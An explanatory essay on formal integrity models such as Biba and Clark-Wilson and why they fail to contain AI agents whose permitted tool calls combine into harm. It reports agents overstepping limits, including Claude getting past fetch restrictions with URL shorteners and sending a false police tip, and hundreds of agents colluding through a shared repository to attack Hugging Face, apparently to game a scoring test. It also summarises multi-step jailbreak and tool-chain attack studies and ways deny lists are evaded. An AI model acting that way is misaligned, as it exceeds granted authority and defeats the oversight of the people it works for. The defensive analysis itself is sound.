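# Formal integrity models and AI agents that compose unforeseen sequences of actions

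## What were integrity models built to protect, and from whom?

Integrity models are formal rules that keep the data in a computer system valid by limiting who may change it and how. Researchers wrote the best-known ones in the 1970s and 1980s, first for the armed forces and then for banks and other businesses. People are using these ideas again because of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and ordering its own tool calls, which are requests to outside functions that, for example, read a file or send a payment. Whether the old models can constrain an agent depends on what their designers assumed about the people and programs of their time.

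### Who may do what

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which requests a system carries out. Each request comes from a principal, the person or agent that holds some authority and answers for the action. The request names an object, such as a file or an account, and an operation on it, such as reading or changing it. In older literature, "subject" means the principal or any program running on its behalf. Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, describe the classical way to record permissions as a table with a row for every subject and a column for every object, where each cell lists the kinds of access that the subject has to the object.

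A permission is a single cell of that table. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "authority" more broadly, for everything a principal may reach and every effect it may produce. They point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone.

A table of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it. A reference monitor does this by checking each access a program attempts against the policy. The idea goes back to a study by James Anderson for the US government in the early 1970s, which set three requirements: the monitor must check every access, it must be safe from tampering, and its builders must be able to prove that it enforces the policy correctly. Designers try to keep monitors small to make that proof easier.

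*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for agents, with the language model on the untrusted side. The monitor may consist of several gateways, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens.

### Secrecy and validity

A policy can protect confidentiality, which concerns who may read something, or integrity, which concerns who may have written or altered it. The military started with confidentiality. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, which addressed US Air Force concerns about shared mainframes, gives every document a classification and every user a clearance. A program may not read above its level or write below it. The ban on writing to a lower level protects against hostile software. Without it, a doctored program run by an officer with a Secret clearance could copy secrets into an unclassified file for the program's author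 to collect.

Secrecy controls do not keep data correct, and a single secrecy level cannot specify both who may read data and who may change it. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba gave the example of a military database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read it because many unimportant programs consult it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

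Biba defined integrity fairly narrowly, as a program's being trusted to follow a defined code of behaviour, whatever the merits of that code. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program behaves properly, and the model then protects it from corruption by others. Biba compared the dangers to threats against a person's life. One program may overwrite another's data, which is like a knife attack, or supply it with false data or a doctored subroutine, which is like poisoning its food. Biba left programs that were faulty or malicious from the start to program verification.

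### Biba's rules and the low-water mark

Every subject s and every object o receives an integrity level, written il(s) and il(o). Biba suggested grading objects by the damage that sabotage of them would do. The strict version of the policy has three rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), so a trusted program never takes in less trustworthy data.
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), so an untrusted program never alters more trustworthy data.
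- s may call on another subject t only if il(t) ≤ il(s), so an untrusted program cannot get a trusted one to act for it.

The rules are valuable because a short proof shows that information following them never ends up at a higher integrity level than it started from. Suppose information passes from object to object in n steps, each carried out by a subject. At step i, the subject sᵢ has to read the old object oᵢ and change the new one oᵢ₊₁, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Chaining the steps together gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). This holds whichever programs acted, in whatever order and for whatever purpose, so it covers sequences that nobody foresaw, provided the levels were right to begin with. The proof doesn't establish that the data are true, since a trusted program can write nonsense at its own level without breaking a rule.

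The strict policy prevents a trusted program from reading a great deal of useful data. Biba's low-water mark policy, for which the same theorem holds, lets the program read any object but can lower the program's level as a result. After program s reads object o, the new level of s is the smaller of il(s) and il(o). A Top Secret program that reads a Secret object becomes a Secret program and can no longer change Top Secret objects.

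But a program's level can only go down. Biba admitted that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can lock itself out of the objects it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. He also tried lowering the levels of objects along with those of programs, but thought this variant unsuitable. It makes bad changes visible but does not prevent them, and careless programs would eventually bring everything in the system down to the lowest level.

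LOMAC, an extension of the Linux operating system, implemented the low-water mark with two levels, high for system files and low for the network. Any program that receives network traffic drops to low immediately, so an attacker who hijacks it and gains an administrator's command line still cannot write to the password file. Anderson and colleagues also note the drawbacks that routine tasks such as logging become awkward and need specially trusted code, and that a virus that has infected the low level can keep copying itself over the network.

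Biba's model applies to AI agents in much the same way as to network programs. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) interpret several current defences as forms of the model. An agent that reads a web page or a stranger's email drops to the integrity level of that text and may not then authorise a consequential action. The only legitimate way to regain a higher level is endorsement, an authorised step that raises the trust label of data.

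### Fraud, conflicts of interest and collusion

Integrity levels do little against a dishonest bookkeeper, who is authorized to write in the ledger at the correct level and can still make false entries. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in 1987 with a model meant to keep a company's records valid even when the threat is an insider with legitimate access. Their model grew out of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a firm posts each transaction as a credit in one book and a debit in another. Different clerks usually keep the two books, which must balance at the end of the month or, in a bank, at the end of the day. No label on a single record can capture whether the books balance, because that depends on all the records together.

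*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) deals with advisers who serve competitors, such as a market analyst at a financial firm who must not advise one company while holding inside knowledge of a rival. The UK Stock Exchange's rules on such cases had the authority of law. Strictly speaking, the policy protects confidentiality, but it belongs with the integrity models because it came out of the same shift from military to commercial security and because the danger lies in a combination. The analyst may see either company's file, but not both. Brewer and Nash explicitly defined a user as a human being, so the policy was meant to guard against people.

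Separation of duty is far older than computers. If one person controls a purchase from beginning to end, that person can invent the purchase and hide the evidence. So a company has different employees raise the order, accept the delivery, pay the invoice and balance the department's budget, and a bank may require two managers to approve any transaction above a certain amount. Most frauds then need at least two people, so the strength of the protection depends on how hard it is to find an accomplice.

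### The assumption that the requests are known

These models govern requests but leave others to determine where the requests come from. Biba relied on programs that an outside authority had already verified. Clark and Wilson assumed that clerks worked through a fixed set of accounting programs. Brewer and Nash's analyst was free to choose among clients, but the firm and the law defined the job. In each case, a designer could review in advance the operations that the business needed.

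Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, find that sixty years of access control have assumed that code the principal trusts fixes the set of requests. This broad claim is somewhat unfair to the models of the 1970s, since Bell and LaPadula expected hostile programs and Biba's theorem holds for any order of operations. Wei and Xiong are more careful when they compare the generations of access control. They attribute the fixed request set to the early permission tables, and say the integrity models assume that data have labels before anyone uses them and keep those labels afterwards.

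The fixed request set matters for the integrity models mostly during setup, when someone has to verify the programs, assign the levels and divide a job into duties. These tasks require knowing what the job consists of.

Permissions are easier to check when a program is fixed. A phone app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the tasks require them. An agent has no such program to analyse, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open one page and write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. Clearing the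 agent's memory and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Continuing without clearing it means working out new permissions while the memory contains text written by strangers.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the loop behind this. The language model processes its context, meaning all the text currently available to it, and proposes a tool call with an operation and its parameters. Other software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes the next call. The sequence forms one call at a time instead of being written in advance by a programmer, and it depends partly on documents and messages that outsiders may have written.

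Wei and Xiong describe the request set as "authored, not specified". In their example, an agent must draft a report from approved records. It could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both plans produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to another company. Under the principle of least privilege, a component receives only the permissions that its task requires. A designer who grants exactly the permissions the second plan needs satisfies the wording of this principle but still grants too much, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing the records.

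Integrity models coped with human employees, who also make their own plans, in large part because accounting programs limited what a clerk could do and a clerk who opened a supplier's letter did not normally take orders from it. An agent may follow instructions in such a letter, and a permission check catches only part of this problem. *AC4A* (2026), which presents a permission system for agents, acknowledges that the system can keep actions within the permissions granted but cannot ensure that they are the correct ones.

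### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical firm buys equipment for several client companies and gives the routine work to an agent that has eight tools.

| Tool | What one call does | Why the job needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Opens a message in the purchasing inbox | Suppliers send quotes and invoices by mail |
| Create a vendor | Adds a supplier and its bank details to the register | New suppliers turn up regularly |
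| Raise an order | Commits the firm to a purchase | This is the core of the work |
| Record a delivery | Marks goods as received | The accounts must match the warehouse |
| Pay an invoice | Transfers money to a registered vendor | Suppliers expect payment on time |
| Read client files | Opens a client's budget and requirements | The agent has to know what to buy |
| Manage archives | Moves or deletes old records | The firm keeps records for a limited period |
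| Send mail | Sends a message to any address | Suppliers and clients have questions |

The firm has permitted each of these tools for a good reason. A reference monitor intercepts every call the agent makes to a tool and checks it against the list of permissions. An employee types a request such as "get the new laptops delivered and settled by Friday". Nobody has written down an order of steps, so the agent works out which messages to open, whether the supplier is already on the register, and what to do first.

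Biba's low-water mark policy would stop most of this agent's work almost immediately. Suppose the firm assigns a high integrity level to the vendor register, orders, delivery records, payment system, archives and client files, and a low level to outside mail. When the agent opens the first supplier quote, its own level drops to low. It can no longer create a vendor, raise an order, record a delivery, pay an invoice or change the archives. It can still read mail and client files, and send mail. Restarting the agent restores its high level but erases the quote from its memory.

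Before the agent can do any work, the firm must assign an integrity level to every kind of record and decide who may endorse a quote or an invoice, and after what checks. Biba's theorem then applies to any plan the agent writes, except at endorsement, where integrity depends entirely on the person or program that approves.

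## How can actions that are each permitted add up to harm?

The purchasing agent's reference monitor checks each call against a list of permissions, so its decision doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier. But whether the call does any damage can depend on what the agent read an hour ago or whether another copy of a file still exists. Compositional harm is harm that results from a combination of actions that are each permitted. The purchasing agent could cause it in at least five ways, and a monitor would need different information to catch each one.

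### Five patterns

Suppose a client has $30,000 to spend on laptops this quarter. The agent opens the client's file, finds the figure, and writes to a supplier to ask what $30,000 will buy. The firm permits both actions, but together they reveal to the supplier the most the client will pay. Biba's low-water mark policy would not prevent this, because it allows the agent to read client files and send mail.

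Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give a more general version. A tool that reads files and a tool that makes web requests may each pass a security check, yet an agent that has both can send an internal document to an outside server. In another of their examples, the data stays inside the organisation, but a database tool passes confidential records to a planning tool that has only the safeguards for ordinary internal data. To catch either case, a monitor has to track where the data in each tool call came from. Comparing an outgoing message with the file's text won't always reveal the source, because a language model can reword what it has read.

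Permitted changes to stored records can also combine to destroy data. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on tool-using agents, describes a user who makes three requests involving a patent application. The user first asks the agent to compress the document into a ZIP archive to save space, and then to delete the original, on the grounds that the archive contains everything. Finally, the user asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, saying they are mostly old downloads. The agent complies, and because the original is already gone, this last step destroys the only copy of the application.

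The purchasing agent could do the same by accident. Suppose two archives each hold a copy of a signed delivery note. On Monday the agent deletes one copy as a duplicate. On Thursday, in a new session, it deletes the other because an out-of-date index still lists the first. Both deletions follow the firm's rule about duplicates. To prevent this, the monitor would have to know which copies exist at the time of each deletion.

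A limit on each action does not limit their total. Suppose the firm lets the agent place orders of up to $5,000 without a manager's approval. The client's staff ask for laptops a few at a time, and the agent orders them in batches of four for $4,800. Six batches cost $28,800. The seventh brings the total to $33,600, which is over the client's budget, although the order is identical to the first. Since n orders of at most b dollars each can cost up to nb dollars, a limit per order guarantees that spending stays within a budget B only while n ≤ B/b, which here means up to six orders. Beyond that, the monitor needs a running total and a record of which orders count towards the same budget.

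The purchasing agent also performs alone the steps that separation of duty would divide among several employees, from creating vendors to paying invoices. Suppose an invoice arrives from an unknown supplier for goods that nobody ordered. The payment system requires a registered vendor, an order and a delivery record that match the invoice. The agent has been told to settle everything by Friday, so it treats the missing records as overdue paperwork and creates them. The payment then goes through, because the system checks the invoice only against records that the agent itself created. A clerk who did this would probably be part of the fraud, but the agent may only be trying to finish its task. The monitor lacks a record of who carried out the earlier steps for the same invoice.

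Dividing the job among several agents gives only limited protection, because agents can affect one another through shared files. The firm might have one agent handle the inbox and another, which never opens outside mail, handle the vendor register and payments. When a message arrives with new bank details for a supplier, the first agent copies them into a shared file of notes on suppliers. The second agent reads the notes, registers the new details and pays the next invoice. If the message was forged, the firm loses the money, even though neither agent could both read the message and make the payment. Each agent's trace, the ordered record of its actions in one run, looks normal. To detect the fraud, the monitor would have to follow the bank details across both traces and back to the original message.

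*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same route between the tools of a single agent, where files, database records, search indexes and caches carry data from one step to a much later one. Shared memory also makes the damage harder to reverse, according to the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

These patterns overlap in practice, and the forged bank details involve at least two of them. They are still worth distinguishing because a rule that stops one may not stop the others. For example, if the firm banned outgoing mail after the agent read a client file, the ban would protect the client's budget figure but would not prevent the seventh order.

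### Attacks made of harmless-looking steps

In a study first published in September 2025 and later revised, Li and colleagues built 483 test cases like the patent example. Each is a chain of two to six tool calls that ends in harm. They set the cases in simulated environments for banking, travel, office work and other domains, and tested agents running on eight language models, the newest from June 2025. A simulated hostile user had up to three attempts to get the agent to take the last step.

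The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, and in more than 90% for seven of the eight models. The rate was 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small, which was sometimes not capable enough to complete the harmful task. Outright refusals were rare, at 1.2% on the third attempt.

The experiment behind the 91.2% figure measures how readily agents comply with harmful requests at least as much as it measures the effect of combining steps. The agents received a history in which the early steps had already happened, rather than carrying out those steps themselves. The study required only the steps before the last one to be harmless. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried a single request for the final harmful action, without the history. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, and part of that gap may come from the extra attempts that the full attack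 allowed.

The attacks also did worse outside the simulations. In the main tests, the attacker knew everything about the environment. Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on live file and browser tools, where the attacker knew only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. On 32 matched tasks with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the attacks' success rate fell to 35.5%. It was 12.5% when the attacker had to improvise without a chain prepared in advance, and this difference is better evidence that the chains themselves matter.

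The researchers then tested five defences, all of which add text to what the agent reads. The figures below are attack success rates for GPT-4.1 on all 483 cases.

| Defence | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Special characters that mark off the user's text from the system's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A warning about ten known kinds of failure | 85.1% | 93.2% |
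| An instruction to summarise what the user has been trying to achieve | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| An instruction to weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The instruction to weigh harms and benefits tells the agent to consider the whole conversation, because actions that look harmless in isolation may be harmful in combination. It helped noticeably against the first attempt, but most of the benefit had gone by the third, after the attacker had adapted to the agent's replies. The guidelines learned from earlier attacks kept more of their benefit, though they had the advantage of being based on experience with the same environments. These are all single runs, so small differences between defences don't mean much. On three other models, the attacker's final success rate was between 74% and 93% against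 the four defences that did not learn from earlier attacks.

Attackers who knew the exact wording of the defence did worse, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They tended to argue around the instruction, for example by calling the request hypothetical, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The ordinary attack let the conversation continue towards a last step that looked natural. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works because of the context rather than clever wording.

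Each of these defences relies on the language model under attack to detect the attack. The study did not test monitors outside the model that inspect the log of actions or compare the state of the system before and after.

### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

Wu and colleagues looked for security holes in 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools between them. They used fuzz testing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to find the ones that make it misbehave.

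Their method, ChainFuzzer, first searches the source code for tools that can do serious damage if someone else controls their input, such as a tool that runs commands on the computer. It found 199 such tools. It then works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach them, which produced 2,388 candidate chains. Next, it looks for requests that reliably make the agent follow each chain, and it found them for 2,213. Finally, it feeds in hostile data and checks whether the harmful effect occurs.

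Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them, or 83%, needed more than one tool. In their main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they lead the agent to run a stranger's code. When the researchers switched off the part of ChainFuzzer that looks for chains, it found only 63 vulnerabilities, so testing tools one by one would have missed most of them.

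The 83% is a share of the findings from a method built to look for chains, so it does not measure what share of real accidents involve several tools. The study also covers only five kinds of flaw, all of which end with hostile text reaching a powerful operation such as a system command, a database query or a web request. Many of these flaws can be fixed largely within a single tool. The researchers recommend that dangerous tools accept only fixed commands with validated parameters, or contact only approved web addresses. Such a check on the last call would stop the attack without any knowledge of the earlier calls. It would not prevent the harm in the examples of the delivery note and the client's budget, where the last call is ordinary.

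### Harm without an attacker

Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 depend on a malicious user and the other 140 on malicious content from outside. The attacks by Li and colleagues also start with a malicious user. But nobody in the example of the seventh laptop order means to harm the client, and incidents in 2026 confirm that agents can overstep their limits without an attacker.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and, in other cases, worked around restrictions on data access, with minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

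The police tip is weak evidence about combinations because it involved a single bad action, sending a form that the model should not have sent. Another group of cases in Anthropic's report is more relevant. Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages by using URL-shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one. Shortening an address and fetching a page are both everyday actions, and the limits failed only when Claude combined them.

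*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the independent evaluator METR, describes a much larger example of effects passing between agents. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages through a shared software repository, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an automated test would score their work.

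The attack went well beyond what the agents had permission to do, and many of them recognised that it was outside their task. Only the message channel fits the definition of compositional harm. But the channel let hundreds of agents pool their efforts and achieve things that none could have achieved alone. Someone reviewing any one agent's permissions would have found an unremarkable ability to install software packages.

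### How often it happens

None of this work measures how often compositional harm occurs when people use agents for ordinary jobs. Li and colleagues kept only the chains that worked in the test environment, and Wu and colleagues counted software flaws, not accidents. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a representative sample of ordinary runs and would have to identify those in which permitted actions combined to do damage. It would also be useful to compare agents with human employees, who delete last copies and overspend budgets too, but neither study does this.

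Large collections of agent records do exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, carried out after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about break-ins, but a search for internet access would not find an agent that had deleted both copies of a delivery note on the firm's own machines. Much of the material also came from evaluations and training instead of daily work.

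Benchmarks that score one call at a time cannot measure the missing rate either. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models through scenarios in areas such as finance and employment, and collected 17,420 results. The models sometimes refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. The paper's main safety measure counts a run as safe if it contains no forbidden call, so a run of only permitted calls passes even if their combined effect is harmful. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this limitation.

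Some of the harm would also be hard to find afterwards. The two deletions of the delivery note happened in different sessions, and the firm might not notice the loss until an auditor asks for the note months later. The firm would have to keep its logs that long and link them across sessions and agents. It would also have to decide which outcomes count as harm, because the logs would show only permitted calls and no violations to search for.

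## Why can the forbidden combinations not simply be listed in advance?

A firm that knows some harmful combinations of permitted actions might give its reference monitor a deny list, with entries such as "opening a client's file and then writing to a supplier". This can prevent accidents that the firm has already thought of. It does much less to prevent others, partly because there are so many combinations and partly because nobody knows which of the rest are harmful.

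### Counting the combinations

Schneider and colleagues tested their method on a catalogue of 32 tools, ten typical of a company's infrastructure and 22 modelled on those of a coding agent. These tools can be combined into 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three, which a security team could review given enough time, but also into 201,376 sets of five and about 4.3 billion sets of any size. Order and repetition can matter too, and there are 32¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences of ten calls.

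These figures count only the names of the tools. An order for a whole-dollar sum up to $5,000 could be any of 5,000 different calls, even before the agent picks a supplier, and an email can contain any text. Adding a 33rd tool adds 32 pairs and 496 triples to the review and doubles the number of sets.

Banning sets of tools wouldn't help much, because the purchasing agent needs all eight of its tools to do its work. There are only 256 possible sets, and someone could review them in an afternoon, but if the firm bans the combination of reading client files and sending mail, the agent can no longer ask suppliers about the equipment a client wants. A useful list would have to describe calls with their arguments and history, and there is no practical limit to the number of those.

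There are too many sequences to go through one at a time, but a general rule can exclude an endless number of them. "Never let the orders for a client exceed its budget" is one such rule, and Biba's theorem covers every order of operations. To write such rules, however, a designer has to know what makes a sequence harmful.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

One tempting shortcut is to check every pair of tools and assume that larger sets are fine if all their pairs are. Schneider and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A company divides its network into zones A, B and C, and requires a session to stay in zones that all of its tools permit. Three tools have these permissions:

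| Tool | Permitted zones |
|---|---|
| Tool 1 | A, B |
| Tool 2 | B, C |
| Tool 3 | A, C |

Tool 1 is permitted in zones A and B, tool 2 in B and C, and tool 3 in A and C. Tools 1 and 2 can therefore work together in B, tools 2 and 3 in C, and tools 1 and 3 in A, but no zone permits all three.

Checking triples as well does not solve the problem. For any number k, there can be k + 1 tools and k + 1 zones, with each tool barred from a different zone. Any k of the tools can share the zone that bars only the remaining tool, but no zone allows all k + 1. So a review that checks only sets of up to k tools can miss a conflict among k + 1.

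Schneider and colleagues say that zones are the only part of their scheme where every pair of tools can pass but a larger set can fail. This seems slightly too optimistic, because another check can have the same result. It blocks a set of tools when it finds a tool that sends data outside, data above the public level, and a strict control on crossing the boundary. In the more permissive of the scheme's two modes, three different tools could each supply one of these conditions, so every pair would pass but the full set would be blocked.

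### A model of joint capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes such cases with a hypergraph, a network whose arrows can start from several points at once. Each point is a capability, something a system can do or has obtained. An arrow from a set S to a set T means that a system with everything in S can also get everything in T.

To find out what a system can reach from a starting set A, the designer applies the arrows repeatedly:

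- C₀ = A.
- Cᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Cᵢ, plus T for every arrow (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ.

The process stops when nothing new appears, and the result is the closure of A, written cl(A). The designer also names a set F of forbidden capabilities. A is safe if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅, meaning the system can't reach any capability in F.

Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one arrow from {u₁, u₂} to {f}. For the purchasing agent, u₁ could be knowledge of a client's budget, u₂ the means to write to a supplier, and f the supplier's knowledge of the budget. Then:

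- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Approving the parts separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. Separate approval fails here because the arrow has two starting points. If every arrow started from a single capability, anything reachable from the union would also be reachable from at least one of the two sets alone.

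Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long studied rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and computing the closure is a standard way to find their consequences. Security researchers have also known for decades that an attacker can combine minor privileges into a major one. In a companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proves that the hypergraph model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a rule language for databases. The theorem is still a fair objection to approving an agent's tools one by one and then declaring the agent safe.

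In the model, an ideal deny list would contain only the minimal unsafe sets, which are the unsafe sets that become safe when any one member is removed. These are enough because removing a capability from a safe set never makes it unsafe. Spera states that deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. The companion paper repeats the claim, but it looks like a mistake. A set B can be tested by computing the closure of B and then the closure of B without each of its members in turn. That takes |B| + 1 runs of a procedure that Spera shows to be fast. If the problem were also coNP-complete, P would equal NP, which is a famous open question.

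The list can become unmanageably long. Suppose some harm needs 16 ingredients, and two different tools can supply each one. Describing this takes 32 tools and 33 arrows. Every choice of one tool per ingredient is a minimal unsafe set, so the list would have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, entries.

Even so, the monitor wouldn't need the list. It could store the 33 arrows and compute the closure of whatever tools the agent has. Forbidden combinations are manageable in Spera's model because every arrow and every forbidden capability is given in advance. Someone has to supply them, which is the difficult part, and a single missing arrow can make an unsafe set look safe.

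The model also leaves out some of the purchasing agent's problems. It has no quantities, so the designer can represent the seventh laptop order only by inventing a capability such as "has already ordered six batches". Capabilities also never expire, so a deleted delivery note stays deleted in the model even if the firm restores it.

Spera also measured how often agents' work involves joint dependencies, where one step needs several earlier results together. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one, with rates of 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the runs by hand. Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more datasets.

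Most of these dependencies are probably harmless. A travel agent, for instance, needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. The figure suggests that a model with only single-source arrows would misdescribe a large share of agents' tasks, but it doesn't measure how often the combinations do harm.

### Why software cannot find them all

If people can't supply every dangerous combination, a program can't always work them out from a description of the system either. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* for one important kind of danger, the spread of permissions.

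Harrison and colleagues started from the usual table of subjects, objects and rights, and added commands that change it. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a short series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In their simplest example, a user who creates a file becomes its owner and can then give other users the right to read it. Users may issue the commands in any order. Harrison and colleagues considered this important for modelling real systems, and it suits agents as well.

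They asked whether any sequence of commands can give a subject a particular right to an object that it should not have. They called a system safe if no sequence can, and proved that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every system.

The proof shows that the commands can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Rights in the table represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and creating new subjects makes the tape longer. The commands leak the right only when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also always predict whether a computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

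The question does have an answer for some restricted systems:

- **One operation per command.** Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single basic operation, but called such systems "not terribly realistic". Even their own file example doesn't qualify, because it creates a file and enters the owner's right in one command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this case is. Their correction leaves it decidable.
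- **No new subjects or objects.** The table then has a fixed maximum size and only finitely many possible states, so a program can in principle search them all. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.
- **A fixed set of sharing rules.** Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976, now called the take-grant model, where subjects can pass rights along only in a few prescribed ways. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, notes that the time needed to decide safety there grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

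Harrison and colleagues noted that their theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a useful class of systems.

The theorem also covers only the spread of permissions, which is one part of compositional harm. The purchasing agent can't change its own permissions, so no permission leaks in the 1976 paper's sense, however many false invoices the agent pays. The theorem matters more for agents that can share folders, create accounts or start other agents and delegate authority to them. Removing those powers may make the system possible to analyse.

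Agents that write and run code raise a similar difficulty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) treats an agent as a language model that asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. It calls a run unsafe if the agent ever requests a program that behaves exactly like a known dangerous one.

An agent might first run a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, run a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether p finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Inspecting each program just before it runs doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always tell whether a program is one of them. Franco and Gershenson show that limiting memory and running time makes prediction possible in principle,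 but PSPACE-complete.

The paper's title overstates its result. The proof rules out a perfect test of what a program does, but a filter can still refuse every program that it can't prove harmless, though it will also refuse many useful ones. A designer can also control what a program can reach. A program that would delete a company's files does little damage on an isolated machine that has no access to them.

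### One effect, many routes

A deny list can fail simply because there is usually another way to do what it forbids. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call two actions effect-equivalent (a ≡ₑ a′) when they have the same effects. They point out that an agent could send the same data out through email, a web request, a browser, a shell (a tool that runs typed commands) or another agent; a rule against only one of these routes would leave the other four open.

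An agent doesn't need bad intentions to find the other routes. If its job is to get a document to someone and the mail tool blocks it, uploading the document to a website is a sensible next step. Claude did the same kind of thing when it used URL-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages.

Zheng and Yang conclude that the monitor has to check for the effect, not only for the name of one tool. This is good advice, but the definition is hard to apply. An email usually leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox and a web upload does not, so strictly speaking their effects differ. The firm has to decide which differences to ignore. It also has to know what each action does, which is feasible for a tool that pays invoices but not for a shell, where the effect depends on the program the agent writes.

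Hand-written rules can depend closely on particular tools. AgentSpec checks each tool call against such rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also created AgentSpec, compared it with their own newer defence in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. They wrote rules for each of four simulated settings (office work, banking, team chat and travel), then applied each set to the other three. The rules caught at most 2% of the attacks in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 20% in the other. For instance, a rule about posting to a chat channel did not cover the office suite's email tool.

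Deny lists that search for suspicious text have the same weakness. An attacker can often evade such a list by rearranging a command's options or encoding the command so that it no longer matches the pattern. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested one on attacks against coding agents. The list stopped 43.9% of the attacks and blocked none of the 120 ordinary requests. The researchers wrote the attacks to test their own defence, so the percentage may not carry over to real attacks.

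A list can also go out of date even if nobody at the firm changes anything. Many agents get their tools from outside servers, and Hegelich and colleagues cite the danger that a server's owner replaces a harmless tool with a malicious one after installation. The tool's name and description may stay the same.

### Listing what is allowed instead

The standard reply is that the firm should instead list what the agent may do and have the monitor refuse everything else. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended this in 1975, and Hegelich and colleagues quote their principle of "permission rather than exclusion".

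An allow list blocks any new tool until someone approves it, so the firm doesn't have to think of every way to send a document outside. If the firm approves only a few narrow tools and no shell, it knows every kind of call the agent can make.

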